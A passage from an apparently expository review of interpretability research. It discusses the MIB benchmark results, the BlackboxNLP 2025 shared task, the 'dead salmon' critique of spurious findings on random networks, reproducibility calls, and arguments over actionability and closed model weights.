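The direct way to rank connections is to patch each one separately, which takes a great many runs of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from derivatives. If patching changes a value from $a$ to $a'$, then

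$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

This is the approximation behind salience, and it has the same weakness when the function curves sharply. An improved version averages the derivative over several points between the two inputs. It had the best average results, with CMD scores between 0.00 and 0.22, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Exact patching scored 0.02 on the *Mary and John* task with GPT-2 but a much worse 0.49 with Qwen-2.5, a small model from Alibaba, where the improved approximation scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because exact patching was so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and because the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

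The second track tests whether a model follows a proposed algorithm. For 17 + 25, the usual school method carries a 1. A method names the features that it believes hold the carried digit, and the evaluators replace them with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the features do hold the carried digit, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. These are averages over the layers of Llama-3.1 8B:

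| Features | Position of the right answer | Country of a city | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% | 58% | 54% |
| Single dimensions of the vector | 66% | 53% | 47% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 58% | 50% | 38% |
| Whole vector | 46% | 47% | 35% |

DAS, which trains on the proposed algorithm, usually did best. Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than the raw dimensions they were meant to improve on. On addition, results were at chance for Gemma-2 and weak for Llama, and Mueller and colleagues think these models may not represent a carried digit at all. A low score on this track can mean either that the method is poor or that the model does not use the proposed algorithm.

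They conclude that the benchmark separates good methods from bad ones and that the field has made real progress. The evidence supports the first claim well, but the second assumes that finding a circuit or a variable is the right goal. They acknowledge that any benchmark reflects a view of what matters.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP 2025 turned the benchmark into a contest with hidden test data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track and one team entered two methods in the other track. Arad and Belinkov were also members of one of the circuit teams.

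That team, led by Yaniv Nikankin, noticed that a connection could seem to help on some examples and hurt on others, so they estimated its effect on many random resamples of the training data and dropped connections whose effect did not have a consistent sign. Philipp Mondorf's team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Nikankin's entry had especially strong CMD scores, while Mondorf's had the strongest CPR scores, so the winner depended on the metric. On the *Mary and John* task with GPT-2, Mondorf's average had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the improved attribution method and 2.30 for exact patching.

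Arad and colleagues overstate the results when they write that all the entries matched or beat the strongest baselines. A third team's method, which traces whole paths through the network, reached a CMD of 0.02 with GPT-2 but 0.57 with Qwen-2.5, not far from a random circuit's 0.72. Many entries covered only a few of the models and tasks. The organisers didn't compare how long the methods take to run. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had criticised NLP leaderboards for the same omission five years earlier.

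In the other track, Lea Hirlimann's team extended DAS with non-linear functions and raised its average score for locating the variable for a city's country from 58% to 70% on Llama-3.1. Arad and colleagues welcomed the gain but warned that a sufficiently flexible method can locate almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have. They compared this to probes that memorise their labels and asked for more controls.

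### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate gives about 30 false alarms in 600 tries.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same kind of problem. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and compared many measurements of its vectors with each sentence's sentiment. Some correlations were nominally significant, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance, even though the network had learned nothing. They cite similar results for saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, circuits and the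 kind of causal test that MIB uses.

A standard correction for multiple tests removes the spurious correlations. The probe's success is harder to deal with because, as Zhang and Bowman had found, even a random network preserves information about the words in a review. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network.

They call this a low bar. They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Suppose two attention heads each copy *Mary* to the output, and either one is enough. A researcher who switches off the first head sees no change and concludes that it plays no part. Another keeps only the first head, sees the right answer, and concludes that it alone produces that answer. Both experiments are sound, and switching off both heads at once would resolve the conflict.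 Probes have a different problem because many classifiers can fit a limited dataset, and restricting the classifiers' complexity helps. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its margin of uncertainty and naming rival explanations.

Little of this was new to people who had followed the disputes over probes, and Méloux and colleagues cite much of that work. They add to it by showing that many later methods have the same weakness. A method that gives a false explanation of a random network may still be right about a trained one, but plausibility alone is not enough evidence for an explanation.

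### A call for replications

The organisers of BlackboxNLP cited such findings when they announced a special track on reproducibility for 2026. In the call, they ask for papers of up to six pages that repeat established results with random baselines, report effect sizes, and try other models and datasets. They acknowledge that such work is hard to publish.

As part of this effort, BlackboxNLP also set a Reproducibility Challenge, in which participants re-examine a published paper under one or more of four themes:

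- Baselines: strengthen the methods that the original paper compared itself with, including trivial ones.
- Ablation: remove parts of the method to find out which of them produce the result.
- Generalisability: try other models, tasks or software.
- Benchmarking and evaluation: use different metrics, or ask people whether the output helps them.

The organisers welcome negative results as evidence of where a claim stops holding. They say the challenge aims to enrich earlier work, not to question its validity. This may encourage the original researchers to cooperate, but a failed replication does raise doubts about the validity of their work. Submissions closed at the end of July, and accepted papers are due to be presented at the workshop on 28 October 2026.

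### Judging research by what people can do with it

Results can be reliable without being useful. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want the field to judge its work by actionability. Their co-authors include Mor Geva, Naomi Saphra, Sarah Wiegreffe and Marius Mosbach, whose earlier citation study ended with a similar call. They call research actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards goals outside interpretability, where an action is a decision that people would not have made without the insight.

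Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a paper specifies the action. "This could inform safety research" scores low, and instructions that someone could carry out score high. Validation is how well evidence supports the action's usefulness. Orgad and colleagues rate the study of feed-forward layers as memories low on both dimensions because it recommended nothing specific. They rate ROME, which edits those layers to change facts stored in the model, high on both.

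Orgad and colleagues describe three groups of barriers to the practical use of interpretability research. First, reviewers accept papers on new methods without asking for an application, and may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Second, many studies use small models and artificial tasks, often predicting a single word, and compare interpretability methods only with one another. Third, the methods are hard for outsiders to use. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning, as AxBench did.

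As evidence, they report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable. This figure is a poor measure of the whole field. It could be too high because one critical reviewer was enough to count a paper, or too low because people who submit to such a workshop have probably tried to be practical.

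Orgad and colleagues also argue that a successful application shows that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour, but this is only partly true. Ordinary fine-tuning changed facts almost as reliably as ROME without relying on a theory of where the model stores them, and Jacovi and Goldberg had already pointed out that an explanation can help people without being faithful to the model.

Whether an explanation is useful also depends on who receives it. A radiologist wants to know if a diagnosis rests on medically relevant features, and a developer looking for a fault needs to know something more specific than that two layers interact. According to Orgad and colleagues, Calderon and Reichart had already stressed in *On behalf of the stakeholders* (2025) that researchers should define whom an explanation is for, and noted that NLP interpretability often fails to generalise beyond the domains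 where it started.

### Curiosity and closed weights

David Bau, who worked on ROME and MIB, defended research for its own sake in a 2025 essay, "In defense of curiosity", arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to useful insights. Orgad and colleagues likewise write that exploratory work is necessary even when it leads to no immediate action.

Some of their own examples support Bau's position. The account of feed-forward layers as memories motivated later work on editing models. The discovery of induction heads, they write, influenced the design of Mamba, an architecture that competes with the transformer. A reviewer who demanded a validated application might have rejected the original studies. But these are remembered successes, and nobody has counted the exploratory papers that had no such influence. Some researchers also value understanding whether or not it leads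 to applications, as several respondents to Mosbach's survey said. A better record of applications would not settle that disagreement.

Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and internal activations, which companies often keep private for their strongest models. The largest model in CausalGym, AxBench or MIB has 9 billion parameters, but the safety concerns that motivate much of this research are mainly about far more capable systems. Developers can analyse their own models, as Anthropic did when it examined internal activations during a safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside researchers usually can't repeat such an analysis or run it on a randomised copy of the network.
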